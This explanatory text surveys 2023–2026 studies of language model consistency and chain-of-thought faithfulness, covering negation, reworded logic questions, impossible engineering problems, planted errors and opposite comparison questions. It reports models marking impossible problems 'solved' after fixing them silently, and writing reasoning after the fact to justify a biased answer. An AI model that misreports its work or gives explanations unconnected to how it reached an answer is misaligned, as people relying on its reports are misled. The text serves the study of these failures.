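The result of a check also depends on how a researcher obtains the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When the probabilities were taken from the model's first word, their sum differed from 100% by an average of 29 percentage points, and the model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model stated its probabilities in writing, the average difference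 was 12 points. A system that gave each of the three labels a probability of one third, and each negation two thirds, would pass this check perfectly without reading the text.

Systems that combine several models face a further problem, because nothing ensures that the models' estimates are consistent with each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists an example in which different models gave the three possible party outcomes of the 2026 election for governor of New York probabilities of 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%.

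### Controlled rewording

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of questions, each with an original and four reformulations that isolate particular logical operations. In one original, the premises are "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" and "it is raining", and the question is whether the ground is wet. The *contrapositive* version replaces the first premise with "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". In other versions, the question is whether the ground is *not* wet, or whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

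GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the original questions right, but got all five versions right in only 86.6% of families. Part of this gap comes from asking more questions. If the model had a 98.9% chance on each version and its errors were independent, it would get all five right 94.6% of the time. The rest of the gap suggests the reformulations were harder.

The table shows the share of families in which GPT-5.4 got all five versions right, with its reasoning setting at "none" and at "high". Each category has 50 families, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

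| Category | None | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| Negated "and" and "or" statements | 100% | 100% |
| Inferences with several steps | 100% | 100% |
| All families | 86.6% | 86.6% |

More reasoning nearly eliminated errors on nested negation but made results on quantifiers much worse, where the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions. Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers match the answer key, so a model that answered "cannot be determined" to all five versions would fail without ever contradicting itself. The drop to 20% therefore shows that the model made more errors, but not necessarily that it contradicted itself more often.

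Some of the wording is also hard for people. One question is, "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", and a speaker who means that cats are mammals might say either yes or no. English speakers can hear a negative question as leading, so Li and colleagues instead asked whether it is true that the label is not X. But ambiguity can't explain all the errors, since o4-mini got all five versions right in 96.9% of the same families.

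### Negation in open questions

Models do much worse when they have to supply a different answer of their own. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is *not* the capital of Spain?". Nearly any other city would be a correct answer to the second question. After answering the original question correctly, the models repeated that answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

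In the six open models, greater confidence in the original answer went with more repetition, whereas a person who is sure that Madrid is the capital should find it easier to rule out Madrid. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal computation of four of these models and found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens some favoured alternative, such as Paris. The model repeats "Madrid" if the weakening isn't strong enough. A reader doesn't need to know the capital of Spain to see that the two answers conflict, although the questions are unusual and a model might reasonably treat them as typing errors.

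*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) applied similar rules to the word probabilities of 12 small models trained only to predict text. Its tests, called ProbCT, cover negation, exclusive categories and implications. For example, if "dog" is an acceptable way to finish "A golden retriever is a…", then "mammal" should be too.

ProbCT treats the two completions as independent events and calculates the chance that the rule holds. If a model gives "dog" 90% and "mammal" 60%, the rule has a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% chance of failing and a 64% chance of holding. Two coin flips would satisfy the rule 75% of the time, because only one of the four combinations breaks it. The model therefore does worse than chance here.

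The models beat chance on only 16% to 23% of the negation examples. Larger models did worse on implications, where the share fell from 80% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45% for the largest. Richardson and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the larger models worse reasoners. A likely reason is that people call a golden retriever a dog more often than a mammal, and larger models predict what people write more accurately. ProbCT adjusts for the number of plausible next words, but a word's probability is still an indirect measure of whether a model treats a statement as true.

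### Easy questions every time

A model can also be unreliable without contradicting itself. Humanity's First Exam, for example, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 simple questions in families of four. The best of the 18 models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all four questions right in 92.4% of families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Researchers could score the engineering templates in *EngTrace* the same way, by requiring a model to solve every variant of a problem.

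The top five models averaged 85.8% on whole families. A model that got 96.2% of single questions right would have the same score if its mistakes fell at random. The five models' actual accuracy on single questions is close to that, so their errors seem to be scattered over many families. If the errors had come from a few impossible families, the whole-family scores would be higher.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, so these scores exaggerate how often models fail easy questions in general. Most of the remaining errors (73%) involved visual perception, such as reading the colours of letters in a neon sign. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text, so the exam is better evidence of unreliable perception than of bad logic.

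### Impossible problems

Another way to change a question is to make it impossible and test whether the model reports this. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable problem and a version with a single value or assumption changed to make the described situation impossible. Two independent numerical methods confirmed the impossibility. The models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them about flaws.

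In one problem, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads make the left end rise by 3.49 mm. The impossible version states that a gauge shows the end 2.84 mm *lower*. The models responded in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed it out, ignored the gauge, solved the rest and reported "solved".
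- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading without questioning it.

Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of their 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and in 11 of them the model solved a corrected problem but still reported the original as solved. A logic solver such as VeriCoT's looks for contradictions between the steps of one text, but here the contradiction is between the text and the status that follows it. Software that read only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer reading the reply would see. In five of the 11 cases, the correction appeared only in the prose.

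The model found the flaw, and neither "solved" nor "cannot solve" describes a solution that ignores one bad reading, so calling this a failure of reasoning would be too harsh. Yang and Wang later replaced the "cannot solve" option with "flawed" and asked four models to name the defect.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, "cannot solve" offered | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" offered | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" offered | Valid problems solved, "flawed" offered |
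| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The change helped the models reject impossible problems, but three of them then solved fewer valid ones. A developer who tested only the impossible versions would have missed this decline.

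The results also vary between runs. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest. Eight of the 12 missed rejections involved the same type of beam problem, where ignoring the gauge is a natural way to repair the problem. AI raters, rather than engineers, classified the replies, although numerical checks supported their finding that models had solved corrected problems.

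### Editing the reasoning text

All these tests compare a model's answers to different questions. Faithfulness tests instead edit the written steps, as in the negation test described earlier.

An early study, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives its final answer after three of ten sentences and never changes it, the other seven may be *post-hoc*, meaning written after the model settled on a conclusion. According to the paper, post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and other reasoning can be unfaithful. A solver who finds the answer in three sentences and uses the next seven to check it would produce the same pattern.

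Later work shows that researchers can easily confuse faithfulness with other properties. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counts reasoning as unfaithful if wrong steps come with a right answer or right steps with a wrong one. It found 7 and 17 such cases in samples of 50 from two sets of logic problems, mostly wrong steps with right answers. But an invalid method can be reported faithfully, as when a pupil writes "cross out the sixes" and does exactly that.

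Comparing answers with and without reasoning text can mislead too. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer either way when they already had a strong belief about the question, but their reasoning text was more likely to be unfaithful when their beliefs were weak. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) adds that text can be unfaithful without being post-hoc, if its steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

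In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) introduced errors and other changes into partial solutions to grade-school problems, then asked 13 models to finish the solutions. They used 100 problems for each type of change.

| Change | Average accuracy, original text | Average accuracy, altered text | Largest drop for one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% | 58 points |
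| Different units | 94.8% | 86.2% | 33 points |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 17 points |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 15 points |
| Irrelevant extra text | 97.8% | 97.4% | 6 points |

Wrong calculations lowered the scores of small models most. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did no worse than before. Model size mattered much less for the other changes. The results for units are less reliable, because many questions don't specify the unit for the answer.

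After an error is planted in a partial solution, a model can still get the right answer either by correcting the error or by not using the written steps at all. When a partial solution stated that 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash labeled it a typo, corrected it and got the right answer. This is good reasoning, and the text explains the result. If the model had not used the written steps, the text would not explain its answer. GPT-4o-mini, given 42 + 14 = 54, halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, so its answer was wrong but clearly depended on the text. An experimenter therefore has to read what the model writes after the edit as well as check the answer.

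The false claims worked like the planted hints described earlier, and some of their effects were indirect. In one problem, someone who did 30 squats yesterday plans to add 5 each day. After reading that the author "thinks 40 + 5 = 4", Ministral 8B answered 60 instead of 45. It didn't use the false sum, but decided that the daily *increase* should grow by 5. Its new argument follows from that reading and doesn't mention the claim that apparently prompted it.

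These experiments used solutions from a dataset, so they show how models treat text they are given. A model might rely more, or less, on steps it wrote itself.

### Opposite questions with plausible arguments

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested both consistency and faithfulness without editing the models' text. It gave 15 leading models pairs of yes-or-no questions that compared the same two things in opposite order, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Unless the rivers are equal in length, one answer must be yes. Some models answered no to both and changed their arguments to fit.

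Each argument can look reasonable by itself. The paper concludes that the models often had a bias towards one answer and wrote reasoning to justify it. A model might instead recall different facts each time, such as two published lengths for the same river. Its answers would then be inconsistent even if each text accurately described how it reached them. The paper considers this explanation but argues that several lines of evidence point to justification after the fact.

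### When the text has to explain the answer

Suppose the pupil cancels the sixes in 16/64, gets 1/4, and then writes out a correct division of the top and bottom by 16 because the teacher wants to see working. The written argument is valid, so anyone can rely on it to accept 1/4. But it misleads readers about what the pupil will do with 13/34, where cancelling the threes gives a wrong answer.

Someone who needs only the conclusion can still rely on a valid argument, wherever it came from. For example, an engineer can accept a beam calculation if the assumptions match the real beam and the equations hold.

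A model's actual process matters when someone needs to predict its next answers, and when its stated reasons support a judgment but don't prove it. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make 1,560 bail decisions. In 78 cases, it denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made that suspect's criminal record *worse*. An explanation that cited the record would have sounded reasonable in each case, but a more serious record can't justify a more lenient decision. A court would learn more about what drove the decisions by changing one fact at a time than by reading the explanations.
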